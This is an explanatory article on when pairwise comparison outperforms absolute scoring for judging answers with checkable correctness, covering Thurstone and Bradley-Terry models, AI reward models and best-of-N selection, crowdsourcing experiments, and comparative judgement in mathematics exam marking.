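# When pairwise comparison beats absolute judgement for tasks with checkable answers

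## What is the difference between comparing answers and checking them?

In absolute judgement, a judge, either a person or an AI model, looks at one answer by itself and scores it or marks it correct or incorrect. Machine learning researchers call this pointwise evaluation. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers together and says which is better, or that they are equal. Psychologists worked out the mathematics of comparison in the 1920s, and AI developers now use both methods to train language models and to choose among their outputs. The choice of method matters most when a question has a right answer that nobody can easily look up each time.

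*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) used 60 mathematics contest problems, each with eight proofs from OpenAI's o4-mini model. A judge could assess the eight proofs for one problem, A to H, in two ways. Under absolute judgement, the judge reads A, gives it 5 marks out of 7 or calls it wrong, and then judges B separately. Under pairwise comparison, the judge reads A beside B, chooses the better one, and moves on to another of the 28 possible pairs. The ground truth is whether A is in fact correct, regardless of what any judge thinks.

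When the judge is a language model, the difference between comparing answers and checking them lies in the wording of the request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a pointwise template for requesting a rating from 1 to 10 and a pairwise template for requesting the better of two responses. Either template can also include a reference answer. A verifier is a program or model that judges a single answer correct or incorrect. A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, which developers use to train another model or to select among its outputs.

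Selecting one answer out of N is called best-of-N selection. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a version in which a model produces N answers independently and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Two figures bound what this can achieve: pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct. With the eight solutions, a random pick succeeds at the rate of pass@1 and a perfect judge at the rate of pass@8.

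### Choosing, verifying and measuring

If a judge only has to choose one of eight solutions, ranking them is enough. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* includes a proof that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-N selection, whatever scores it gives them.

Checking whether solution A is correct is a different task from comparing it with the other seven solutions, and can be done without them. Mahdavi and colleagues call comparing selection and checking verification. They separate the two because a developer who wants to reward a model for each correct proof needs a verdict on each proof. Sometimes there is only one response to judge. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) considers a judge that gates each step of a process as it runs, and must either let a single response through or stop it.

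The remaining job is measurement, which means placing items on a scale so that the distances between them are meaningful. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) turns comparisons between texts into positions on a single scale, such as how negative an advertisement is. An examiner who marks out of 7 also needs a 5 given today to mean the same as a 5 given last week. This agreement between a judge's scores and a fixed scale is called calibration. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric-based grading and educational feedback among the uses that require it.

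A judge whose scores are fairly accurate across many prompts may still be poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 score four chatbot responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and choosing the top-scored response achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, so the judge could reach a fairly good overall correlation by recognising which prompts tended to get good responses.

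Landesberg also gives an example in which four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives all four the same high score. The scores may be reasonable as descriptions, but choosing by them means picking at random, with an expected quality of about 0.74. The reference scores in this study rated general response quality, so the percentages may not carry over to mathematics, but the distinction between scoring answers and choosing among them does.

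A judge can also compare answers perfectly and still choose one that fails. One of the datasets that Mahdavi and colleagues used has 29 problems with 16 proofs each, and only 14 of the problems have even one proof that human graders scored at 6 or more out of 7. On the other 15, even a judge that always chose the best proof would choose a failed one.

### When only part of the truth is available

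Ground truth usually covers only some items or some aspects of an answer, or it arrives after the judgement is needed. If someone could check every solution completely and immediately, there would be little reason to compare them.

Many contest problems end in a number that anyone can check against an answer key, but a correct number does not show that the argument for it is sound. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions by three leading AI models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a false step. Any false claim counted, even if nothing later depended on it, so the share of correct answers with no sound argument behind them must be smaller than 24 in 154. In mathematics, Mahdavi and colleagues list some flawed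 ways that models reach the right number: assuming what they have to prove, trying a few small cases instead of giving a proof, or relying on a lemma that does not exist.

Checking programs raises a similar difficulty, because tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) re-examined SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems write patches for 500 issues in real software. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the benchmark's own tests, or 19.78%. In one case, the correct patch had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so it accepted 25 patches that lacked the conversion.

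A false positive is a wrong answer that a judge or verifier accepts, and the false positive rate varies a good deal with the purpose of the tests. Developers wrote the SWE-Bench tests to confirm particular repairs, while organisers of programming contests write tests to catch wrong programs. For contest tests, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that 4 of 216 programs that passed but differed from the reference solution were wrong (1.85%). It also cites an estimate of 6.5% from a sample of 101.

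In other cases, only some of the items have a complete check. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions that Yeadon and colleagues had collected, because resources were limited. Answer keys can also be wrong. Of 99 questions that the team reviewed closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. People make mistakes when judging proofs too. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the people who labelled one large collection were 90.4% accurate.

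Finally, the truth may come too late or be too expensive to obtain every time. A judge that decides whether each step of a running process should go ahead cannot wait to see how the process ends. A training run needs a score for every answer the model produces, far more than any panel of graders could mark. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes what has become the usual solution. People ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, the developers trained a reward model on the resulting comparisons, and the reward model then scored the answers during training.

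### From comparisons to scores

Turning comparisons into scores requires a theory of why a judge prefers one item to another, and why the same judge sometimes changes their mind. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed one in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He was interested in qualities like the excellence of handwriting, which have no physical scale, and he distrusted direct ratings because people differ so much in their use of superlatives. In his theory, a specimen's impression on a judge varies from one look to the next. The impressions follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution around a most common value, and the judge prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment.

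In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the scatter is the same for every item, and in the usual reading the scatter of one item is independent of that of another. Write a and b for the typical impressions that solutions A and B make, and use the standard deviation of the scatter as the unit. The difference between two impressions then has a standard deviation of √2, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b)/√2),

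where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo with proposing the same formula first, for chess results in 1929. In their basic forms, neither model allows ties.

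Suppose judges prefer A to B in 75 comparisons out of 100. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap a − b is the logarithm of the odds, ln(75/25), or about 1.10. Under Thurstone's Case V, it is √2 times the point on the normal curve with 75% of the area below it, or about 0.95. These gaps are in different units, but the models' predictions can be compared directly. If judges also prefer B to C in 75 comparisons out of 100, the gap between A and C is twice as large, and A should beat C in 90% of comparisons under Bradley-Terry and 91% under Thurstone. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice.

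The models can also estimate the results of comparisons that nobody made. Bradley analyses a taste test with 372 comparisons among four variants of a food product, in which no taster compared the third variant with the fourth. In his version of the formula, each item has a positive strength, and P(A beats B) is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. (The scores a and b above are the logarithms of these strengths.) The estimated strengths of the third and fourth variants are 0.229 and 0.143, which implies that the third would win about 62% of the time.

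Such a score measures whatever sways the judges. If they favour a confident tone, a confident solution gets a higher score whether or not it is correct. A property that influences the judge but has no bearing on correctness is called a distractor feature. A good statistical fit does not rule out this influence. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry scores can perfectly represent a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers.

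### The missing zero point

Both formulas contain only the difference a − b. Adding the same constant c to every score doesn't change that difference, because (a + c) − (b + c) = a − b. Scores of 1.5 for A and 0.4 for B give A a 75% chance of winning, and so do 101.5 and 100.4, or −8.5 and −9.6. The same holds for all 28 pairs among the eight solutions. Eight correct solutions that vary in elegance can therefore produce the same table of wins and losses as eight wrong ones that vary in how bad they are. More comparisons make the estimates of the gaps between scores more precise, but they can't establish what score counts as correct.

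Anyone who fits these models must set the zero point by convention. Thurstone used one of the specimens as the origin. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) requires the scores to add up to zero, and Bradley requires the strengths to add up to one. OpenAI's developers shifted their reward model so that responses written by their human labellers scored zero on average. This gives the scale a recognisable reference point, but a score above zero still does not mean that an answer is true.

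Reward models are even less constrained, because their training comparisons are normally between responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, and that the constant can differ between prompts. A solution with a reward of 3 on one problem is therefore not necessarily more likely to be correct than a solution with a reward of 1 on another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that converting such a score into a probability requires a further calibration step.

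Thurstone knew that locating a zero takes a different kind of question. In *The Measurement of Value*, a 1952 lecture, he describes asking several hundred people whether they would rather have birthday presents A and B together or present C alone. Adding a constant to every value adds it twice on one side and once on the other, so the answers depend on where the zero lies. Proofs cannot be added together like presents, since two poor ones are not worth one good one. The missing information about the eight solutions therefore has to come from an absolute judgement of at least some of them. A marker who establishes that D is correct and E is not has put the boundary somewhere between those two, provided that the ranking follows correctness.

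## Why are people often more accurate when they compare, and what does comparing cost?

A judge's standards vary, so the same examiner may be more generous in the morning than in the afternoon. When the examiner looks at two answers together, some of this variation affects both and cancels out when they are compared. Thurstone observed that someone who looks at two specimens of handwriting in an unusually tolerant mood will see a little more merit than usual in both. The perceived difference between the specimens therefore varies less than the impression of either one.

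The complete form of Thurstone's law allows for this. With a and b as before, let σ_A and σ_B be the standard deviations of the two impressions, and r the correlation between the two errors in the same judgement. Then

P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b)/√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)).

A positive r makes the denominator smaller and the judge more accurate. Thurstone noted that r can also be negative, because an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse than it would alone. He expected this contrast effect to be strong for lifted weights and shades of grey but slight for complicated things like handwriting. He set r to zero in the simpler versions of the law, including Case V.

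### Is any judgement absolute?

The psychologist Donald Laming went further and argued that every judgement compares one thing with another, so no judgement is absolute. Some of the evidence comes from experiments on loudness. People who try to identify tones by their loudness make many more mistakes once there are more than about five to tell apart, and the same happens on other sensory scales. When people give numbers to a random series of tones, the number for each tone depends on the tone before it. Lockhead (2004), in *Absolute judgments are relative*, likewise argued that people judge stimuli in relation to contexts and memories rather than simply reporting the intensity of each one.

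Other psychologists think people match what they hear or see against examples stored in long-term memory. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (Guest, Adelman and Kent, 2016) presents evidence against the idea that people identify a stimulus by comparing it with the previous one.

Both theories suggest that separate scores can mislead someone choosing between two answers, because the judge's standard of comparison can change from one score to the next. If Laming is right, the judge marks solution A by comparing it with whatever they saw earlier, and marks B by comparing it with something else. The difference between the marks then includes the difference between those two reference points. If the judge relies on remembered examples instead, those memories can shift between marks.

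It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond loudness and similar qualities. The more an absolute judgement depends on finding a definite fault, the less a comparison can improve it. For example, a judge who notices that a proof divides by zero doesn't need a second proof to know that the step is invalid, however lenient the judge feels.

### Seven experiments with paid workers

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured how much comparing helps. They ran seven experiments, each with 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Every task had questions with numerical answers. They randomly assigned each worker either to type a number for each item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number.

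Five of the seven tasks had known answers. Workers estimated the share of a box filled by each of 25 circles, the ages of ten people in photographs, the distances between 16 pairs of American cities, the number of misspelled words in each of eight paragraphs, and the pitch of ten piano notes. The other two tasks, rating ten advertising taglines and rating the relevance of 20 images to a search for "Internet", had no right answer.

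To compare the two versions, the team turned the scores into orderings. If a worker typed 34 for one photograph and 41 for the next, the team recorded that the worker had judged the second person older. A tie counted as half an error. For the taglines and images, the team counted how often workers disagreed with each other.

In the 2014 version of the paper, the error rates for comparing and scoring were 6% and 18% for circles, 17% and 46% for city distances, and 40% and 46% for spelling mistakes. Shah and colleagues revised several figures for the 2016 version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The scoring error for distances fell from 46% to 20%, so the largest gap nearly disappeared. The time for scoring distances also fell, from 305 seconds to 144, while the time for comparing spelling rose from 144 seconds to 316. The table gives the 2016 figures.

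| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Image relevance (disagreement) | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
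| Taglines (disagreement) | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was more accurate in all five tasks with known answers, but by very different amounts. The published standard deviations allow a rough check of whether these gaps are due to chance, assuming that about 50 workers did each version and that their answers were independent. The gap for circles is far too large to be chance, and the gap for piano notes probably is too. The gaps for ages, distances and spelling could easily be chance. Counting spelling mistakes is the most similar of these tasks to finding errors in a proof or a program, and comparing hardly helped there. However, both groups' error rates on that task were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it may have been too hard to show much difference.

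The times also can't be compared directly, because workers who compared seem to have given fewer answers. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) re-analysed six of the seven data sets, leaving out the circles. It used 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 orderings derived from scores, or about six per worker, in tasks that averaged about twelve items. A worker who compared ten photographs therefore probably made five choices, while a worker who scored them typed ten ages. On that basis, each choice took about 6 seconds and each typed age about 7. For the taglines, a choice took about 50 seconds and a rating about 34. Ten typed ages also put all 45 possible pairs in order, while five choices cover only five pairs.

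### Why scores do not already contain the comparison

Scores can be turned into an ordering but can't be recovered from it, so they seem to contain everything that comparisons do and more. It may therefore seem odd that comparing could ever be more accurate. Under a related theorem in information theory, the data processing inequality, anything computed from Y alone cannot hold more information than Y about whatever Y measures. For example, an ordering derived from typed ages can't hold more information about the true ages than the typed ages do.

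The inequality does not apply to direct comparisons, because the workers who made them worked from the photographs, not from the typed ages. Their choices are a separate set of observations with their own errors. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by first giving each a number and then subtracting.

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of data could have the same distribution, as they would if people compared items by mentally giving each the same score they would type. They rejected this with a p-value of 0.003, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about three times in 1,000 if the distributions were the same. The test doesn't show what causes the difference. For example, someone might sense two ages fairly precisely but lose some of that precision by typing round numbers.

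### How a comparison cancels drift

A simple model shows where the extra accuracy can come from. Suppose solutions A and B have true qualities a and b, and a judge scores them on separate occasions. Each score contains two errors. The first is drift in the judge's standard, which may be generous on one occasion and harsh on another, with standard deviation s_b. The second is an error about the particular solution, such as missing a good idea in it, with standard deviation s_e. All the errors are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero:

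score of A = a + drift on the first occasion + error about A

score of B = b + drift on the second occasion + error about B

The variances of independent errors add up, even when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference between the scores therefore has an average of a − b and a variance of 2(s_b² + s_e²). If A is the better solution, the scores put the two in the right order with probability

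Φ((a − b)/√(2(s_b² + s_e²))).

In a direct comparison, the judge applies a single standard to both solutions. The drift adds the same amount to each impression and disappears from the difference, which leaves a variance of 2s_e². The probability of a correct choice becomes

Φ((a − b)/√(2s_e²)).

This is Thurstone's complete law with r equal to s_b²/(s_b² + s_e²), the share of the variance that comes from drift.

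Suppose the true gap is 1 and s_e = 0.5. If the judge's standard is unsteady, with s_b = 1, the difference between two scores has a variance of 2.5, and the scores give the right order about 74% of the time. A comparison has a variance of only 0.5 and is right about 92% of the time. If the standard is steady, with s_b = 0.2, the variance for scores falls to 0.58 and their accuracy rises to 90.5%. The comparison is still right about 92% of the time, so it improves accuracy very little.

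Drift also does less harm when it is slow. If the drift on the two occasions has correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between scores is 2(s_b²(1 − ρ) + s_e²). A judge who scores B straight after A might have ρ = 0.9. With s_b = 1, the scores would then give the right order 88% of the time instead of 74%. Drift does the most harm when different people score the two answers or when weeks pass between them, as can happen in exam marking.

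In their experiments, Shah and colleagues derived each ordering from consecutive answers by the same worker. A worker who guessed ten years too old for everyone would still have put the photographs in the right order, so differences between generous and harsh workers cannot explain the advantage of comparing in these data. The advantage must come from errors that changed from one question to the next, or from rounding and ties. If they had compared one worker's score for A with another worker's score for B, the advantage would probably have been larger.

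The cancellation works only for errors that affect both answers equally. The effect of a distractor feature that only A has survives the subtraction.

### When comparing adds noise

Comparing can also introduce errors that separate scoring avoids. A judge may forget details of the first proof while reading the second, mix up which argument belonged to which, or let one proof colour the impression of the other, as in Thurstone's contrast effect. If these problems add an independent error with standard deviation s_c to the comparison, its accuracy becomes

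Φ((a − b)/√(2s_e² + s_c²)).

Comparing is then more accurate than using two separate scores only if s_c² is less than 2s_b².

In the example above, setting s_c to 0.5 reduces the accuracy of a comparison from 92% to 88%. The judge with the unsteady standard should still compare, because separate scores are right only 74% of the time. The judge with the steady standard should score the solutions separately, which is right 90.5% of the time. For that judge, comparing loses its advantage once s_c reaches about 0.28, which is a small amount of confusion.

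When a worker compares two circles on a screen, s_c is probably tiny, because both are visible at once. Comparing two long proofs puts more strain on memory, and a judge who marks proofs against explicit criteria may have a fairly steady standard. Both differences favour scoring proofs separately, so the results for circles are a poor guide to results for proofs.

### Choosing between two answers and judging one

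Signal detection theory, which models decisions based on noisy evidence, gives another reason why comparing can produce a higher percentage of correct judgements. Suppose that wrong solutions make impressions with an average strength of 0 and correct ones with an average strength of d′ ("d prime"), both with a standard deviation of 1. Then d′ measures how well the judge can distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.

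In a yes/no task, the judge sees one solution, which is equally likely to be correct or wrong, and accepts it if the impression it gives is stronger than some cut-off. An unbiased judge puts the cut-off at d′/2. The impression from a correct solution then exceeds the cut-off with probability Φ(d′/2), and the impression from a wrong one falls below it with the same probability, so the judge's accuracy is Φ(d′/2).

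In a two-alternative choice, the judge sees one correct solution and one wrong one and picks whichever makes the stronger impression. This is Thurstone's Case V with d′ as the gap, so the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). If d′ is 1, the judge gets 69% of yes/no questions and 76% of two-alternative choices right. If d′ is 2, as in the earlier example with a gap of 1 and an s_e of 0.5, the judge gets 84% of yes/no questions and 92% of two-alternative choices right.

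The judge is equally sensitive in both tasks (d′ is the same), but comparing improves accuracy by providing a second observation. Because the judge knows that exactly one solution is correct, evidence that B is wrong is also evidence that A is right. A yes/no judge could get the same benefit from a second independent look at the same solution, because averaging the two looks reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√2 and raises accuracy to Φ((d′/2)·√2) = Φ(d′/√2).

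It follows that a judge with no drift can do just as well by scoring the two solutions separately and picking the higher score, provided that the scores preserve the full strength of each impression. Verdicts of correct or incorrect do not preserve it. Suppose the judge gives each solution a verdict, with accuracy p, and tosses a coin when the verdicts are the same. Both verdicts are right with probability p², and the judge then picks the correct solution. Exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p). In that case the verdicts match, and the coin picks the correct solution half the time. The overall chance of success is

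p² + p(1 − p) = p.

When d′ = 1, the judge who marks each solution correct or incorrect separately picks the correct one 69% of the time, while the judge who compares the two does so 76% of the time. So when an experiment finds that comparing beats correct-or-incorrect verdicts, some of the difference may come from reducing each impression to one of two values. Scoring each solution on a finer scale could recover that part without comparing them.

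A yes/no judge can also put the cut-off in the wrong place. With d′ = 1 and a cut-off of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the judge rejects 93% of wrong solutions but accepts only 31% of correct ones, for an overall accuracy of 62%. A judge who chooses between two solutions needs no cut-off and stays at 76%. That judge has an easier job, though, because one of the two solutions is guaranteed to be correct.

### One bit per comparison

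A comparison without ties has two possible outcomes, so it conveys at most one bit of information. A score from 1 to 100 can convey up to 6.6 bits. Errors keep both below these limits. In the example with the unsteady judge, suppose A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone looks. A comparison that is right 92% of the time then conveys about 0.60 bits about which is better, while ordering them by two scores, which is right 74% of the time, conveys about 0.17 bits.

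However, scores also give some information about the size of the gap between solutions, and a judge can reuse A's score to place A against every other solution. Comparing A with B helps place C only if other comparisons link C to one of them. Eight solutions can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but 15 comparisons have only 32,768 possible sets of results. Even a judge who never makes a mistake therefore needs at least 16 comparisons, looking at two solutions each time, to be sure of finding the full order, while eight perfect scores would give it directly.

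The choice of pairs can waste comparisons too. Shah and colleagues found that, with d items and n comparisons, the total squared error in the estimated qualities grows in proportion to d²/n if judges compare all pairs equally often or compare every item with one common item. If they compare the items only in a chain, first with second, second with third and so on, the error grows at least as fast as d³/n in the worst case, because small errors build up between the two ends, which are never compared directly. Experiments on circles, ages and city distances, with 140 workers for each task, broadly agreed, with all pairs giving the best estimates and the chain the worst. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, later proved stronger lower limits on the error and confirmed one direction of a conjecture by Shah's team about how the error depends on the choice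 of pairs.

### What the minimax theorem settles

If comparisons are less noisy but each conveys less information, either comparisons or absolute judgements could give better estimates overall. Shah and colleagues addressed this with a theorem about minimax risk, which is the smallest error any estimation method can achieve in the worst case over possible true qualities.

They assume a budget of n judgements for d items. Under scoring, each item receives n/d scores, with noise of standard deviation σ_c. Averaging those scores divides the variance by n/d, so the expected squared error per item is

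dσ_c²/n.

Under comparing, each pair receives the same number of comparisons, and the noise in the difference between two items has standard deviation σ. The true qualities add up to zero, and none is further than B from zero. If n is large enough, the expected squared error per item under Thurstone's model lies between

0.0008κ · dσ²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ²/n,

where κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ)).

All three expressions contain the factor d/n, so once there are enough judgements for the theorem to apply, neither method's advantage over the other grows with the number of items or judgements. The better choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of qualities. Comparisons therefore don't become relatively worse on larger problems, even though each gives only one bit.

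The theorem often does not settle which method is better. If B and σ are both 1, κ is about 0.022, and the two limits for comparing are roughly 0.00002 and 10,000 times dσ²/n. Comparing is then certain to be better only if scores are about 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and scoring is certain to be better only if scores are less than about one two-hundredth as noisy. Almost any real judge will fall between these extremes. The 2016 paper leaves the exact boundary to future work.

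A standard large-sample calculation gives a more useful answer when there are many items of nearly equal quality. Near a tie, a comparison carries 2/π, or about 64%, as much statistical information about the gap as a numerical report of the difference with the same noise. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all pairs then gives an expected squared error per item of about

(π/4) · dσ²/n.

This is smaller than the error from scoring if σ is less than about 1.13σ_c.

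The experiments support a weaker condition, that σ is less than about 1.41σ_c. Shah and colleagues infer this because direct comparisons produced fewer errors than orderings from scores, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2σ_c. When σ is between 1.13σ_c and 1.41σ_c, a single comparison is more accurate than the ordering from two scores, but n scores still give better estimates than n comparisons.

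Comparing is more accurate than scoring for only one of the two judges in the drift example. For both, σ² is 2s_e², or 0.5. The unsteady judge has a σ_c² of 1.25, and comparing leaves only about 31% as much squared error as scoring. The steady judge has a σ_c² of 0.29, and comparing leaves about 35% more squared error than scoring, even though that judge's individual comparisons are slightly more accurate. If reading takes most of the time, it is fairer to count each comparison as two judgements. Comparing is then better only if σ is less than about 0.80σ_c, which is still true for the unsteady judge. Larger gaps between items make comparisons less informative, because the results become easy to predict.

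Shah and colleagues also tested the complete procedure on three of their tasks. They drew five workers from each version 100 times, estimated the qualities from their answers each time, and averaged the results. The squared error was effectively tied for spelling (0.358 from comparisons and 0.350 from scores), but comparisons had the lower error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and city distances (0.168 against 0.330). Comparisons also gave a better ranking in all three tasks. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0 for a random one, was 0.277 for comparing and 0.129 for scoring in spelling, 0.513 and 0.304 for piano notes, and 0.547 and 0.085 for distances.

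The result for distances is doubtful. A tau of 0.085 means about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order. That matches the scoring error in the 2014 paper but is hard to reconcile with the 20% in the 2016 paper, where the estimates from five workers are unchanged. The results for spelling and piano notes are more reliable, and suggest that comparing helps more with ranking than with estimating distances on a scale.

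The theorem also assumes that errors are independent and average out to zero, so it doesn't cover cases where a distractor feature sways every judge. Where the assumptions are reasonable, the choice between comparison and absolute judgement depends on how noisy each one is, which varies by task. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring both noise levels on a few items with known answers.

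## Do comparisons reproduce the marks when exam answers have a mark scheme?

Schools and exam boards use a form of pairwise comparison called comparative judgement. Examiners choose the better of two scripts (students' written answers), usually with no ties allowed, and software uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn their choices into scores. In ordinary marking, an examiner follows a mark scheme, which sets out what earns each mark. Advocates of comparative judgement often cite Thurstone and Laming for the claim that people are better at comparing than at rating.

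Mathematics and science papers are a hard test of that claim. Mathematics mark schemes specify the marks for most items in advance, so they leave less to the examiner than essay mark schemes do. The examiner's standard should therefore drift very little, so comparison has little drift to cancel. The marks are also fairly close to ground truth, so researchers can check the comparisons against them.

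### Ranking mathematics scripts

In *Assessing mathematical problem solving using comparative judgement*, Jones, Swan and Pollitt deliberately chose exam papers that seemed unsuitable for comparing. They took 18 scripts from the mathematics GCSE, an exam that almost all students in England take at 16. The scripts came from six different papers and were up to 47 pages long, and 84% of the marks were for question parts worth three marks or fewer. Twenty-three mathematics education specialists, in two groups, made 301 choices about which candidate was "the more able mathematician". They had seen the questions beforehand but not the mark schemes.

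The two groups' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and their average correlated at 0.91 with the candidates' grades. However, the scripts ranged from grade D to grade A*, and the team had asked for ones well inside the grade boundaries. Most pairs therefore differed by at least a full grade, so the result gives little idea of how well the judges would separate two candidates a few marks apart.

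Many of the judges disliked the task. Some skipped pages or read only the last few questions, and one ignored rotations and probability and looked for algebra and geometry. Some complained that their decisions felt arbitrary, although those decisions agreed with other judges' and with the grades. Reading a sample of the answers probably works because students who do well on hard algebra tend to do well elsewhere. This is good enough for ranking students but would be a poor way to check a proof, because a single false step on a skipped page can invalidate it.

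The same judges also compared 18 scripts from three open-ended tasks, such as designing a sports bag. These scripts were only three or four pages long, and most judges were more comfortable with them. The correlation was 0.84 between the two groups and 0.88 with the marks. Jones and colleagues had expected marking to produce more agreement than comparing on ordinary exam papers, and comparing to produce at least as much agreement as marking on the open tasks. They could not test this because nobody had marked the scripts a second time.

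### Judging without a mark scheme

Jones and Wheadon, in *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*, tested both methods on the same answers, written by 24 pupils who had put a list of fractions in order of size and explained their method. At three other schools, 157 pupils aged 13 to 15 judged the answers for "understanding of fractions". The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to compare pairs and 81 to rate single answers on a slider from 0 to 100. Neither group had marking criteria, but each judge had a strip of paper showing the correct order of the fractions.

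| | Comparing | Rating from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements made | 1,983 | 1,812 |
| Average correlation between schools | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Correlation with experts using the same method | 0.85 | 0.07 |

This is a much larger gap than in any of Shah and colleagues' experiments, and ordinary noise can hardly explain it. If k judges each rate an answer, and the ratings of any two judges have a correlation of r, the average rating has a reliability of

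kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the correlation between the averages of two such groups. Each answer received about 25 ratings per school. Even if two pupils' ratings correlated at only 0.1, the averages from different schools should have correlated at about 0.74. The actual correlations were −0.28, 0.39 and −0.17, so the ratings seem to have had almost nothing in common. Some pupils may not have known how to use a slider from 0 to 100, or may not have taken it seriously.

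Expertise seems to help. One expert also rated the answers from 0 to 100, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the scores from eight experts' comparisons. Jones and Wheadon do not treat the slider as a substitute for ordinary marking, and they consider comparative judgement inappropriate for tests of separately markable items. Their experiment shows that comparing can help judges who lack the kind of standard a mark scheme provides.

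### Papers of unequal difficulty

Exam boards also want to use comparisons to keep grades equally hard to earn from year to year. If this year's paper is harder, a lower mark should earn the same grade. The judging is difficult because a judge has to compare answers to different questions and allow for how hard each set was.

Benton, Leech and Hughes tested this in *Does comparative judgement of scripts provide an effective means of maintaining standards* (2020) by splitting a 100-mark mathematics GCSE paper into two halves. The 16,345 students who took it scored on average 5.0 marks fewer on the second half, so the researchers knew the true difference in difficulty. Six experienced markers each judged 50 pairs of scripts, comparing one student's first half with another student's second half. They had the mark schemes but could not see the marks.

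The team used a method called simplified pairs, in which each script appears in only one comparison. Let d be the mark of the second-half script minus the mark of the first-half script. The researchers fitted the curve

P(judge prefers the second-half script) = 1/(1 + exp(−(α + βd))),

and found the value of d at which the probability is one half, which is −α/β. This came to −3.4, meaning that a second-half script needed 3.4 fewer marks to look as good. The judges had therefore noticed that the second half was harder but had allowed for only about two thirds of the difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.4 to 4.3 marks, so chance does not explain the shortfall.

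The judges' choices followed the marks closely. The correlation between an individual judge's choices and the difference in marks ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, compared with 0.33 to 0.62 in a similar exercise on English literature. Some of this agreement may come from judges re-marking the scripts, which they said was hard to avoid. One said that mathematics "boils down to right or wrong".

Cambridge researchers then ran the same kind of exercise on two chemistry papers, with worse results. The 10,043 students who took both papers scored 5.4 marks fewer on the second, but the five judges' choices implied that it was 1.3 marks easier. The two papers covered different content, which may have made the task harder. One judge's choices almost perfectly fitted a rule of preferring the script from the second paper only if it had at least four more marks. That judge had apparently re-marked the scripts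 accurately and then adjusted for difficulty in the wrong direction.

### Is it the comparing or the number of judgements?

Studies of comparative judgement often report more agreement than studies of marking, but they also collect far more judgements of each script. A marked script usually has one marker, while a script in a comparison study may appear in 10 or 20 pairs.

*Marking reliability studies 2017*, by Holmes, Black and Morin of England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used three history questions from the AS level, an exam usually taken at 17, with 60 answers to each. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners compared pairs of answers on a screen and also ranked all 60, using six or seven sample answers that showed the range of quality. Six to eight examiners had already marked the same answers with a mark scheme.

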